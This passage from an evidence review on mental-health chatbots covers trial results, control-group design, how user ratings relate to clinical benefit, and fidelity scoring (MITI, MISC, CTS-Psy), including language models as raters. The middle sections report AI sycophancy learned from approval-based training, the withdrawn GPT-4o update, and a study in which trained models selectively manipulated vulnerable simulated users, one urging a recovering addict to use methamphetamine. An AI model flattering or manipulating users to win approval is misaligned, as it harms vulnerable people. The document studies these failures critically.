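| Therabot | Waiting list | 210 | High satisfaction; working alliance similar to outpatient therapy | Depression fell 6.13 points, against 2.63, at 4 weeks |
| Amanda | Writing exercises | 258 | Usability 4.19 of 5; alliance 4.75 of 6 | Distress about the problem fell 0.72 points, against 0.68, at 2 weeks |
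| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 540 | Opened 2.4 times as often as the workbook, for 3.8 times as long | No significant difference in depression or anxiety over 6 weeks |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT; no intervention | 147 | 39% completed all sessions, against 62% with ChatGPT | Depression fell 2.67 points more than with no intervention (ChatGPT: 2.47) at 3 weeks |
| Rosie | Book club | 400 | 98.4% asked at least one question | Depression 0.23 points lower and anxiety 0.10 higher at 12 months, neither significant |

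Users liked the chatbot reasonably well in most of these trials, as they did nearly every MI chatbot in the review by Karve and colleagues. The chatbots reduced depression more than a waiting list or no intervention did, but had no clear advantage over a workbook, a writing exercise or a book club. In this small set of trials, the comparison condition predicts the result better than users' response to the chatbot does.

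That reading needs some caution because the trials also differ in their participants. The women in the Rosie trial started with median scores of 3 out of 27 for depression and 2 out of 21 for anxiety, so few had much room to improve. Gong and colleagues did not find the same pattern in their larger set of trials. For depression, the chatbots' advantage was 0.60 over active controls and 0.49 over passive ones such as waiting lists; for anxiety, it was 0.18 and 0.28. The difference between control types was not statistically significant for either condition. However, their "active" category includes usual treatment as well as rival programmes.

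Gong and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the trials whose results were furthest from the rest, and the effect on depression rose to 0.65. They take this as a sign of robustness. But they report that most of the removed trials had active controls. One of these was the Limbic Care trial, which was among the largest and found no advantage over its workbook control. The higher estimate therefore gives little reassurance about how chatbots compare with other forms of help.

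Amanda's users felt that the chatbot did not judge them (4.59 out of 5) and that its replies helped with their problem (4.35). Over two weeks, however, the chatbot and writing groups improved by about the same amount on nearly every measure, including communication with their partner and general well-being. The only significant difference in how the two groups changed was in one pattern of arguing, and it had disappeared by the second week. There was no untreated group, so both treatments may have worked equally well, or people who had just signed up with a relationship problem might have felt better without either.

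Users' ratings are also unlikely to reveal when a chatbot fails to ask about risk, because users cannot easily judge it on questions it never asked. In the trial, researchers who read the transcripts found three conversations with a possible safety concern, and Amanda followed up only one. When one participant wrote of feeling like "just giving up", Amanda did not explore the risk.

The best evidence on whether ratings track clinical benefit comes from randomising people to two treatments and comparing both the ratings and the outcomes. Vowels and colleagues asked the writing group ten questions about the exercises, but only to keep the two conditions alike, and they left the answers out of their analysis. In the ChatMind trial, the number of completed sessions has to serve as a proxy for how much users liked the treatment. McFadyen and colleagues had both groups rate their app or workbook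 every week on satisfaction and other measures, and made recorded use one of their main outcomes.

McFadyen and colleagues found that people using a chatbot app spent nearly four times as long on the same CBT material as people using a workbook, but their symptoms improved no more. The researchers paid participants for filling in surveys but not for using the app or the workbook, so the extra use was voluntary. All the researchers were affiliated with Limbic, which makes the app, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias against it.

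In the ChatMind trial, more people finished the ChatGPT sessions than the ChatMind sessions, but the two groups differed by 0.19 points on the depression scale at the end (95% confidence interval from 2.59 in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's). The interval excludes the 3.3-point difference that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest that matters to patients. The completion figures are hard to compare because the app recorded how many ChatMind sessions people started, whereas ChatGPT users confirmed their own sessions each week. ChatMind users also had to enter a promotional code. More than a third of participants were missing at follow-up by one of the paper's counts, and just over half by another.

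Researchers took Rosie, a chatbot for new mothers, from an acceptability study to a full trial. Nguyen, Aparicio and colleagues (2024), in *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, tested an early version in a study of 29 women, 15 of whom received the chatbot. Of those 15, 14 found it easy to use and 13 used it at least weekly, but 12 were dissatisfied with some of its answers. Depression scores fell in both groups, but the fall was statistically significant only in the Rosie group. Nguyen and colleagues called the chatbot acceptable, feasible and appropriate. A pilot of the Spanish version, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, had much the same result for anxiety and stress.

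Two groups' scores can easily fall by nearly the same amount even when the fall is significant in one group and not in the other. The test of benefit is the difference between the groups, which was not significant in either pilot. The 400-person trial then found average differences of a fraction of a point, with confidence intervals that exclude a benefit of much more than one point on either scale. The pilots were too small to measure efficacy and were not intended to, and their description of the treatment as "acceptable, feasible and appropriate" did not predict benefit in the larger trial.

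### Why a waiting list cannot isolate the therapy

Therabot has the most impressive results of the five chatbots. Gallagher reports that at eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points in the Therabot group and by 4.22 on the waiting list. People without a chatbot therefore improved more than half as much as those given Therabot. The 3.71-point difference is still a good size, and because participants were randomly assigned, something about being given Therabot probably caused it.

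The trouble is that being given Therabot involved several things at once. The change in each group can be written as a sum:

- Therabot group = natural course + attention + expectation + therapy
- Waiting list = natural course − cost of waiting

The natural course includes recovery without help and regression to the mean. Attention is the benefit of having something patient and responsive to talk to, whatever it says. Expectation is the benefit of believing that treatment has begun. The harm of waiting is whatever people lose by knowing that help will come later, for instance if they put off seeing a doctor. Subtracting the second line from the first removes only the natural course. The 3.71 points are therefore the sum of attention, expectation, therapy and the harm of waiting, and no analysis of the same two groups can separate them.

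The attention participants received could account for much of the improvement in their depression. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that they used Therabot for about six hours and sent 260 messages on average, and that they bonded with it about as well as outpatients do with their therapists. The bond alone doesn't show that the therapy itself was working, because participants might also have bonded strongly with a chatbot that discussed films just as warmly, and felt some relief from depression too.

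Expectation can also affect both sets of scores. People in a waiting-list trial know whether they have received the treatment, and they report their own symptoms. Someone who is excited about an AI therapist may rate it highly and also understate their symptoms over the past fortnight. Most of the trials in the meta-analysis have this weakness, and Gong and colleagues judged 16 of the 29 to be at high risk of bias because participants or staff knew which treatment each person was receiving.

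A better control group would get something as attentive and credible as the therapy chatbot, but without the therapy. The ChatGPT group in the trial by Kuta and colleagues comes fairly close. Its members talked to a capable chatbot about whatever was bothering them, with no therapeutic prompt, and their depression fell by almost as much as in the ChatMind group. One explanation is that attention and expectation caused most of the improvement in both groups. But ChatGPT was trained on a great deal of writing about therapy, so it may well have suggested the kind of small practical steps that ChatMind was built to suggest. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the conversations.

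### Whether the users who like a chatbot most improve most

The most direct figures on whether users' ratings track clinical benefit come from a pilot rather than a randomised trial. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 125 American adults with at least mild depression or anxiety to use an LLM chatbot for an hour a week over two weeks. Participants rated it straight after their first conversation. The researchers correlated each rating with the change in symptoms, adjusting for initial severity.

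Greater improvement correlated with finding the replies personalised (0.29), finding the chatbot professional (0.25) and feeling that it understood one's concerns (0.22). The signs are reversed here so that positive means more improvement. Ratings of emotional safety, trust, comfort in sharing and feeling heard had small correlations with improvement that were not statistically significant.

This is better evidence than most of what exists for human therapy because people gave the ratings before any improvement over the following two weeks, so the improvement cannot have caused them. The size of the correlation is also believable, since Flückiger and colleagues found 0.22 for early ratings of the alliance with human therapists. However, a hopeful or easy-going person might rate a new chatbot highly and then report fewer symptoms two weeks later, whatever the chatbot did. The confidence intervals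 are also wide, with the one for feeling understood running from 0.04 to 0.39. With about 110 people, a correlation of 0.22 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.10, so it would be rash to conclude that personalisation matters and trust does not.

In the data, feeling heard and validated was among the strongest predictors of how acceptable people found the chatbot after a week and of how they rated their alliance with it, but it did not clearly predict whether their symptoms improved. This contrast deserves a larger study. If it holds up, a chatbot could become better liked by validating its users more without helping them more.

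The same pilot shows why average ratings and average improvement shouldn't be read together. Fewer than half of the participants agreed that they liked interacting with the chatbot, and only about 40% found its replies helpful for their mental health, yet depression and anxiety fell by 0.32 standard deviations. This doesn't show that liking is unimportant, because the chatbot may not have caused the improvement. The study had no control group and recruited people because their symptoms were raised. Those who started with the worst symptoms improved most, which regression to the mean would produce without treatment. Graupensperger and colleagues, who work for the company developing the chatbot, rightly call the clinical results exploratory.

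Ratings also vary between people for reasons that have little to do with the product's quality. Gallagher describes a text-message service for new mothers at a Philadelphia hospital whose answers were 77% accurate, with no difference between racial groups. But its Net Promoter Score (the percentage of enthusiastic recommenders minus the percentage of detractors) was 53 among Black patients and 18 among White patients, a gap the researchers could not explain. In the pilot by Graupensperger and colleagues, Black participants also rated the chatbot as more acceptable than White participants did. A developer who compared two versions on users from different backgrounds could mistake such a gap for a difference between the versions.

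How much people use a chatbot is no better a guide to who is benefiting. In the Rosie trial, the women who used the chatbot more would count as successes if judged by engagement, but their anxiety scores were 1.63 points higher than those of women who used it less. The obvious explanation is that worried mothers ask more questions, though the researchers say their analysis cannot establish a cause.

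### How user approval becomes a training target

Developers can use ratings to train a chatbot as well as to judge a finished one. A weak link between approval and clinical benefit is more dangerous in training, because training reinforces whatever raises approval, whether or not it helps users.

1. The developer collects approval data. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply, or raters see two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
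2. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these judgements. In the usual method for pairs of replies, the reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 70% prefer A, its score ends up 0.85 higher than B's.
3. The chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty, whose strength is written β, discourages it from drifting too far from the original model.

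Training can turn a mild preference among users into a reply the chatbot almost always gives. If the training runs to its optimum, the odds that the chatbot gives reply A instead of reply B are its original odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose 70% of users prefer A, and the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time. With β = 1, it ends up giving A 70% of the time, which matches the users' preference. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.2, it gives A about 99% of the time, so the 30% of users who prefer B will almost never see it.

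Suppose the woman who wants to cut down on drinking writes, "Awful week. I deserve a bottle tonight." Reply A says that she has been carrying so much and should be kind to herself. Reply B acknowledges the awful week and asks how a bottle tonight would fit with the Saturday morning she wanted with her children. She rates the reply within seconds, while she is tired and wants comfort, so A may well get the better rating. Her drinking six months later would be a much better basis for the reward, but nobody knows that when she gives the rating. Most of the people who found the chatbot useless and deleted it will never rate a reply.

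Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In therapy, it is easily mistaken for good technique. An MI counsellor also sounds warm and avoids arguing, but chooses what to reflect and draws out the client's reasons for change. A sycophantic chatbot endorses whatever the client says, so it encourages sustain talk as readily as change talk. Sycophancy conflicts even more plainly with CBT, in which the therapist asks clients to test beliefs they are attached to and do things they would prefer to avoid.

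On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which many people already used for emotional support. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the model had begun to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

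Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update because of the favourable user results, and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision. The case is not a clean experiment, because the update combined several changes and nobody measured its effect on anyone's mental health. But it does show that users can approve of a model despite a fault that a few experienced people have noticed.

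Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on feedback from users simulated by another language model, in several settings, including therapy-like conversations. Some simulated users rewarded replies that encouraged a harmful habit, and the chatbots learned to give such replies. In one example, a chatbot told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such replies, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

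An average rating or a random sample of a few dozen transcripts would be useless for detecting that. The experiment can't show how many real users would reward such replies, since the researchers decided how the simulated ones behaved. But a few such users are enough to cause the problem, and people who press thumbs-up when a chatbot excuses their drinking are probably more common among those who seek help for drinking than in the general population.

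Experiments suggest that people prefer sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

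This bears directly on the developer's question, because the researchers randomly assigned people to two versions of a chatbot and the version with the higher ratings had the worse effect. The result resembles the invented example of the plain and the charming chatbot, but the participants were not patients, and willingness to apologise after one conversation is not a clinical outcome. Ratings can still be useful, since users also give low marks to replies that are irrelevant, repetitive or cold, and removing those faults makes a therapy chatbot better. The risk comes from optimising for approval after the obvious faults are gone, when agreeing with people may be the easiest remaining way to please them.

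### A treatment that people abandon

A chatbot still has to be acceptable enough for people to keep using it. A calculation with three hypothetical chatbots for drinkers shows how much this matters, assuming that people who stop using one do not change how much they drink.

| | Users who stay | Drinks a week cut by those who stay | Average cut among all who start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
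| Gentler | 70% | 3 | 2.1 |
| Flattering | 95% | 0 | 0 |

A chatbot's overall benefit is the share of users who stay multiplied by how much it helps them on average. The gentler chatbot is only half as effective as the demanding one for the people who stay, but it does more good overall because more than twice as many stay. A developer who cared only about technique would miss this. The flattering chatbot has excellent retention but no overall benefit, because it doesn't help the people who stay.

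Gong and colleagues report that 22% of trial participants dropped out on average, while the proportion who completed the whole programme ranged from 2.8% to 94%. When only 2.8% finish, the quality of the later sessions hardly matters. They also link unusually high dropout to chatbots that gave inaccurate or irrelevant replies. A satisfaction survey can detect this kind of fault if it reaches the people who left.

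Among people who already use a chatbot a reasonable amount, there is little sign that more use brings more benefit. Limbic Care's users spent far longer on their CBT course than the workbook group and did no better. ChatGPT's users finished more sessions than ChatMind's, with about the same results. In the pilot by Graupensperger and colleagues, people who used the chatbot more improved slightly more, but the correlations were only 0.08 to 0.13 and not statistically significant. That pilot paid people $50 a week to reach an hour of use, which leaves little variation in use for detecting a correlation. The Rosie trial also paid people, at 50 cents a question, so the high rates of use in both studies are weak evidence that people would use the chatbots unpaid.

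One finding suggests that the kind of use may matter more than the amount. Limbic Care users who chose its guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then recommends an exercise, had a larger fall in anxiety. McFadyen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since people who choose the most demanding feature may already be the most motivated. A trial that randomly offered the guided sessions to only some users could test it.

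How researchers analyse a trial determines whether its result reflects dropout. In an intention-to-treat analysis, they keep everyone in the group to which they were assigned, including those who gave up after a day, so an unbearable treatment gets a poor result however well it works for the few who endure it. In a completer analysis, they count only people who finished, so the result leaves out the effect of low acceptability. Sixteen of the 29 trials in the meta-analysis counted only completers, and Vowels and colleagues likewise excluded people who did not finish their session with Amanda. Kuta and colleagues ran both kinds of analysis. ChatMind did very slightly better on depression when they counted everyone, and ChatGPT did when they counted only those who had followed the programme, but neither difference was significant. If a developer has a sound intention-to-treat result, satisfaction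 ratings can help explain why people left, but there is no reason to add them to the estimate of benefit, which already includes the effect of dropout.

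## What treatment fidelity is and how it is scored

Somebody would have to read the conversations to find out whether ChatGPT was delivering much the same therapy as ChatMind. Fidelity measures provide agreed rules for this, because two people who read the same conversations without such rules may judge them differently.

### Adherence, competence and differentiation

Treatment fidelity has three parts. Adherence is how far the therapist uses the prescribed techniques and avoids prohibited ones. Competence is how skilfully and appropriately the therapist uses the prescribed techniques. Differentiation is whether an observer could tell the treatment apart from others.

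A session can have adherence without competence. Suppose the woman who wants to drink less tells an MI chatbot, "I could probably leave it alone on Fridays." The chatbot reflects back, "The rest of the week feels impossible," and she agrees and starts listing the reasons. When she says she isn't sure she wants to change at all, the chatbot asks her to pick a start date. When she mentions that her father has just died, it praises her for keeping a drink diary. The chatbot adheres to MI in that it uses a reflection, a question, an affirmation and some planning, but it lacks competence because it uses each at the wrong moment.

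That session would get full marks on a checklist. In *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use*, raters recorded which steps of the protocol the counsellor carried out, and the fidelity score was the share of applicable steps completed. The researchers also scored the recordings with an earlier version of the MITI, which takes skill into account.

A counsellor could also listen very well for an hour without steering the conversation towards change. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, accept that such a session may be highly empathic and clinically appropriate, but it would be hard to tell apart from ordinary supportive counselling. If a trial compared sessions like this with supportive counselling and found no difference, we would learn little about MI, because neither group would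 have received it.

### The four global ratings of the MITI

A MITI rater must know the change goal before scoring a session. The goal must be a behaviour, such as drinking less. "Becoming a better person" does not qualify, because raters could not agree on which of the client's statements favour it. The rater then takes a random 20-minute segment of the session and usually goes through it once, forming four overall impressions and counting ten kinds of therapist behaviour.

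The segment has to be random because a developer who chose the best 20 minutes could make a poor therapist look good. Moyers and colleagues developed the system using audio recordings, so anyone who scores a text chatbot must decide how many messages are equivalent to 20 minutes of speech. Moyers and colleagues warn that the overall impressions are harder to form in sessions shorter than ten minutes, and advise using only the tallies for sessions of two to five minutes.

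The overall impressions are called global ratings. Each runs from 1 to 5, and the rater starts at 3 and moves up or down.

| Global rating | A therapist who gets 1 | A therapist who gets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | Shows no interest in what the client says in favour of changing | Works throughout to deepen and strengthen it |
| Softening sustain talk | Keeps drawing out the client's reasons for staying the same | Works throughout to weaken their hold on the conversation |
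| Partnership | Acts as the expert for most of the session | Shares power, so that the client substantially shapes the session |
| Empathy | Pays little or no attention to the client's point of view | Understands even what the client means but has not yet said |

Two averages follow:

- Technical score = (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) / 2
- Relational score = (partnership + empathy) / 2

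Empathy in this system is narrower than what users mean when they call a chatbot empathetic. Moyers and colleagues tell raters to distinguish empathy from warmth, sympathy and support. Telling the woman she is doing brilliantly does not raise a chatbot's empathy score, even if she enjoys hearing it.

The technical ratings depend on what the therapist uses the techniques for. Open questions and reflections normally count as good MI, but a therapist who uses them to explore why change is so difficult gets a low rating on "softening sustain talk". The chatbot with bad timing would lose points on these ratings for its reply about the rest of the week.

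Raters judge the therapist's efforts, so they should not lower the therapist's score because a client never produces change talk. Likewise, a therapist whose client offers no sustain talk can get a high rating for softening it, as long as the therapist did nothing to provoke any. Moyers and colleagues admit that giving therapists this benefit of the doubt will sometimes produce dubiously high ratings. A chatbot tested on very agreeable simulated clients could be rated too highly for this reason.

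### Counting what the therapist does

For the tallies, the rater divides the therapist's speech into turns, each lasting until the client says something of substance, and divides each turn into complete thoughts, called utterances. An utterance gets at most one code. These are the ten codes, with replies the woman might receive:

| Code | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Neutral facts | "Alcohol often disturbs sleep later in the night." |
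| Persuade | Arguments or advice without permission | "You'd sleep so much better if you stopped." |
| Persuade with permission | Advice she asked for, agreed to or is told she may ignore | "Since you ask, I'd start with two dry evenings." |
| Question | Any question, open or closed | "What are the evenings without wine like?" |
| Simple reflection | Returns what she said with little added | "Wine helps you switch off." |
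| Complex reflection | Adds substantial meaning or emphasis | "You miss the mother you are on a clear-headed Saturday." |
| Affirm | Names a specific strength or effort of hers | "You had an awful week and still kept Friday dry." |
| Seeking collaboration | Shares power over the session | "Would it be all right to look at your diary together?" |
| Emphasising autonomy | Places the decision with her | "Whether you drink on Friday is up to you." |
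| Confront | Argues, shames, blames or warns | "You say you love your kids, and you drink every night?" |

The MI-adherent behaviours are seeking collaboration, affirming and emphasising autonomy, while the non-adherent ones are persuading without permission and confronting. Coders do not code general praise such as "You did great!", and they usually stop crediting repeated affirmations after the second or third.

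When raters are unsure, the rules require them to be cautious about giving credit or blame. They code a reflection as simple if it could be either simple or complex, and a statement as information if it could be either information or persuasion. If a statement could be either a confrontation or a reflection, they don't code it.

Each code is counted at most once per turn. All the reflections in a turn are counted as one, which is coded as complex if any of them is complex. The chatbot's earlier reply to the woman, "Wine is how you switch off after work, and it's taking away mornings with your children. What would a good Saturday look like?", is therefore coded as one complex reflection and one question. The count would be the same if the chatbot had added two more reflections and another question.

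This rule can distort the scores of therapists who write long replies, as chatbots often do. Suppose 40% of a therapist's reflective sentences are complex. If each turn contains one reflective sentence, 40% of the coded reflections are complex. If each turn contains three, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is complex is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so the therapist's percentage nearly doubles without any gain in skill. The rule can also lower the ratio of reflections to questions, because a chatbot that ends every reply with a question can never have more coded reflections than coded questions, however many reflections it writes.

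### From the tallies to a verdict

The tallies yield two further measures:

- Percentage of complex reflections = complex reflections / all reflections
- Reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections / all questions

Suppose a rater scores 20 minutes of a motivational interviewing session and counts 10 questions, 6 simple reflections and 9 complex ones. The rater gives scores of 4 for cultivating change talk, 3 for softening sustain talk, and 4 each for partnership and empathy. Moyers and colleagues suggest a "fair" and a "good" threshold for each measure.

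| Measure | Calculation | Result | Fair | Good | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational score | (4 + 4) / 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | Good |
| Technical score | (4 + 3) / 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | Fair |
| Complex reflections | 9 / 15 | 60% | 40% | 50% | Good |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 15 / 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | Fair |

The manual contains no rule for combining the four verdicts. A cautious reader would call this therapist fair, since two of the measures fall short of good. The verdicts are also quite sensitive to the rater. If another rater gave 4 for softening sustain talk, the technical score would rise to good. If that rater coded two of the nine complex reflections as simple, the percentage of complex reflections would drop to 7/15, or 47%, which is only fair.

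Moyers and colleagues describe the thresholds as expert opinion without data to validate them, although they also write that there was enough evidence to keep the two thresholds for reflections from earlier versions. They intended to set the relational thresholds above the technical ones at both levels, but their table gives 4 for both at the level of good. They set no thresholds for adherent or non-adherent behaviours because they had no data to base them on. A therapist could therefore confront the client several times and still pass on all four measures, as long as the partnership rating did not fall too far.

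### The MISC and the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

The MITI is a shorter instrument related to the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC). In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, Houck, Moyers and colleagues have the rater go through each recording three times: once to give seven global ratings, once to divide it into utterances, and once to code each counsellor and client utterance in order. One of the global ratings assesses the client. Another, called direction, measures how firmly the counsellor keeps to the target behaviour. A high direction rating does not necessarily mean better MI, since a domineering counsellor would also get one.

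Suppose the counsellor reflects that wine is taking away the woman's Saturday mornings, and she answers, "I'd get up with them." A MITI rater records only the complex reflection, while a MISC rater also records the change talk that followed it. Researchers can therefore use MISC scores, but not MITI scores alone, to examine whether reflections tend to bring out change talk, the first link in the chain from therapist behaviour to outcome. However, the MISC takes more work to score. It has more than 30 variables and is expensive to use, according to *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*.

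For CBT, the best-known measure is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). It has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6, and trials commonly require a total of at least 40 out of 66 as evidence of competence. Some items, such as understanding and collaboration, overlap with what the MITI measures. Others cover things that MI does not require, such as setting an agenda, finding the client's key thoughts and assigning homework, so a session that is excellent by one measure could score poorly on the other.

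The CTS-Psy, a related scale for psychosis therapy, allows for clinical judgement. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes its 60 items, each of which a rater marks as appropriately included, inappropriately omitted or appropriately omitted. A therapist who skips the homework because the client arrived in a crisis need not lose a point for it, although the homework would be marked as missing on an ordinary checklist.

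### How far raters agree

A fidelity score can depend on the rater as well as the therapist, so researchers have two or more people score the same sessions independently. To reach good agreement, raters using an earlier version of the MITI generally needed more than 40 hours of initial training, and probably weekly group practice after that, according to *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing*.

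The simplest measure is the percentage of utterances on which two raters agree, but it can be misleading. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues had two certified facilitators of a Colombian MI programme code the same 72 messages. One coded a single message as confrontation and the other coded none. Their agreement on confrontation was therefore 98.6% (71 of 72 messages), even though they never agreed that a message contained it.

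Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses a code:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A rater who never uses the confrontation code agrees with the other rater on every message that rater leaves uncoded. Observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are therefore both 98.6%, and κ is 0.

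When a code is rare, a single message can change κ substantially. The two facilitators each found 14 messages that gave information, and they agreed on 97.2% of all messages, for a κ of 0.91. For complex reflections, which one found four times and the other three, they agreed on 95.8%, but κ was only 0.55. Those figures imply that they both applied the code to only two messages. If they had both applied it to three, κ would have risen from a mediocre 0.55 to an excellent 0.85.

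For scores that cover a whole session, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the variance between sessions divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, meaning the variance due to raters and chance. By the usual standard, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and anything higher is excellent. Rare codes also tend to have low ICCs, because their counts vary little between sessions. If the number of questions has a variance of 9 between sessions and an error variance of 1, the ICC is 0.90. If very few sessions contain any confrontations, the variance between sessions might be 0.25, and an error variance of just 0.25 would lower the ICC to 0.50.

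Jha and colleagues allowed for this when they measured agreement between their two raters. Confrontation hardly occurred in their transcripts, so they added 15 in which a language model played a directive, lecturing therapist. Agreement was good to excellent except on rarer codes such as seeking collaboration. Adding bad sessions is a sensible way to test raters on behaviours they would otherwise hardly see, but it also widens the range of scores, which raises the ICC even if the raters are no more precise.

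Agreement on totals can also hide disagreement about individual utterances. Two raters might each count five complex reflections in a session but agree on only two of them. Lord, Can and colleagues (2015), in *Advancing Methods for Reliably Assessing Motivational Interviewing Fidelity*, tested this with the MISC on sessions from five trials for alcohol and drug use, and found that reliability was generally higher for session totals than for individual utterances. These errors may cancel out in a MITI verdict, which uses only totals, but not when a researcher wants to know which reply prompted which response.

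Raters can also disagree on the global ratings, which provide most of the information about competence. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* reports a trial in which agreement on an earlier version's global ratings was so low that the researchers dropped them and relied on the tallies. The tallies showed which techniques the facilitators had used, but provided much less information about whether they had used them well.

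### Language models as raters

Rating an hour of therapy often takes more than an hour, so researchers have begun to use language models as raters. The model receives all or part of a transcript, with the definitions and decision rules from the manual. It returns a code or score for each item, usually with a short explanation or the passages that support it. To check the model, researchers have people score the same sessions, then compare how closely the model agrees with the human raters to how closely those raters agree with each other.

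In 2026, Cardozo and colleagues ran this check on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 using 72 messages from two practice sessions in Spanish, in which facilitators talked to a chatbot playing an adolescent.

| Code | Two facilitators (κ) | GPT-4.1 with each facilitator (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
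| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0 and 0 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a person at identifying techniques that are visible in the wording. It identified no complex reflections, though the facilitators found three or four. With so few, this could be chance, but missing every complex reflection would be a serious error in MITI scoring, which sets a threshold for the percentage of reflections that are complex. A therapist whose reflections were 60% complex would be scored at 0%.

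The model and the facilitators also completed a 21-item checklist of the programme's steps. GPT-4.1's agreement (κ) was 0.67 with one facilitator and 0.26 with the other, while the two facilitators' agreement with each other was 0.53. Cardozo and colleagues note that there was no single human standard for the model to match. A study with only one human rater could have found the model substantially reliable or barely reliable, depending on the rater.

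*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. It describes a platform in which several language-model agents conduct and score MI and CBT sessions. The platform's scores agreed with the consensus of practising therapists at an ICC of 0.926 for MI and 0.900 for CBT. On MI transcripts that experts had already labelled, the platform identified low-quality sessions with 91.7% accuracy.

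The platform also distinguished scripted experts from scripted novices across 133 MI sessions and 103 CBT sessions. For MI, expert profiles averaged 4.38 and novices 1.13, a gap that any competent rater should notice. If the sessions behind the ICC were split evenly between such extremes, the gap alone would produce a variance of about 2.6, and an ICC of 0.926 would imply an error variance of about 0.2. Among ordinary therapists, whose scores might have a standard deviation of half a point, the same error variance would give an ICC of about 0.54. Comparing two decent chatbots is more like comparing ordinary therapists than comparing experts with novices.

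Pillai and colleagues ran a harder test on recordings of real hour-long CBT sessions for people with psychosis. Expert supervisors rated 30 sessions on the CTS-Psy. Two supervisors rated ten of these, with agreement of κ = 0.71. The researchers then tested three language models using three scoring procedures. In the first, the model scored an item and then explained the score. In the second, it found the relevant passages, assessed them against the item's definition, and then scored the item. In the third, a second model criticised the first model's evidence-based ratings, and the first model then revised them. The researchers also varied how many items the models scored at once, from all 60 to a single category of six.

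Pillai and colleagues preferred a procedure in which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored items from the evidence on one category at a time. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on items the therapist met and on items the therapist missed, where guessing gives 0.50) was 0.72. This fell to 0.67 when the model scored before gathering evidence, and to 0.61 when it worked from the evidence on all 60 items together. The largest of the three models also did much better with evidence first, but the third gained little or nothing. Asking for evidence before a score is therefore promising for some models, and it lets a supervisor check the passages given as evidence.

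The preferred procedure agreed with the experts at κ = 0.46, well below the 0.71 between experts. The 0.46 may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 45 combinations using the same 30 sessions on which they reported its performance. The procedure's average was much more accurate than its individual judgements. Compared with the expert ratings, its estimated error in the overall proportion of items that therapists met was only about one percentage point, because items wrongly passed and items wrongly failed nearly balanced out. Such a rater could help to compare averages over hundreds of sessions, but decisions about a therapist's licence should not rest on its rating of a single session.

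Pillai and colleagues also tested differentiation. In a separate randomised trial, one therapist delivered both CBT and supportive contact, so differences between therapists could not explain differences in scores. Across 102 sessions, the model scored the CBT sessions higher on all five CBT skills. The difference was statistically significant for all but guided discovery, in which the therapist uses questions to help clients reach their own conclusions. This is evidence that the scores reflect the therapy, though telling CBT from supportive contact is easier than telling good CBT from mediocre CBT.

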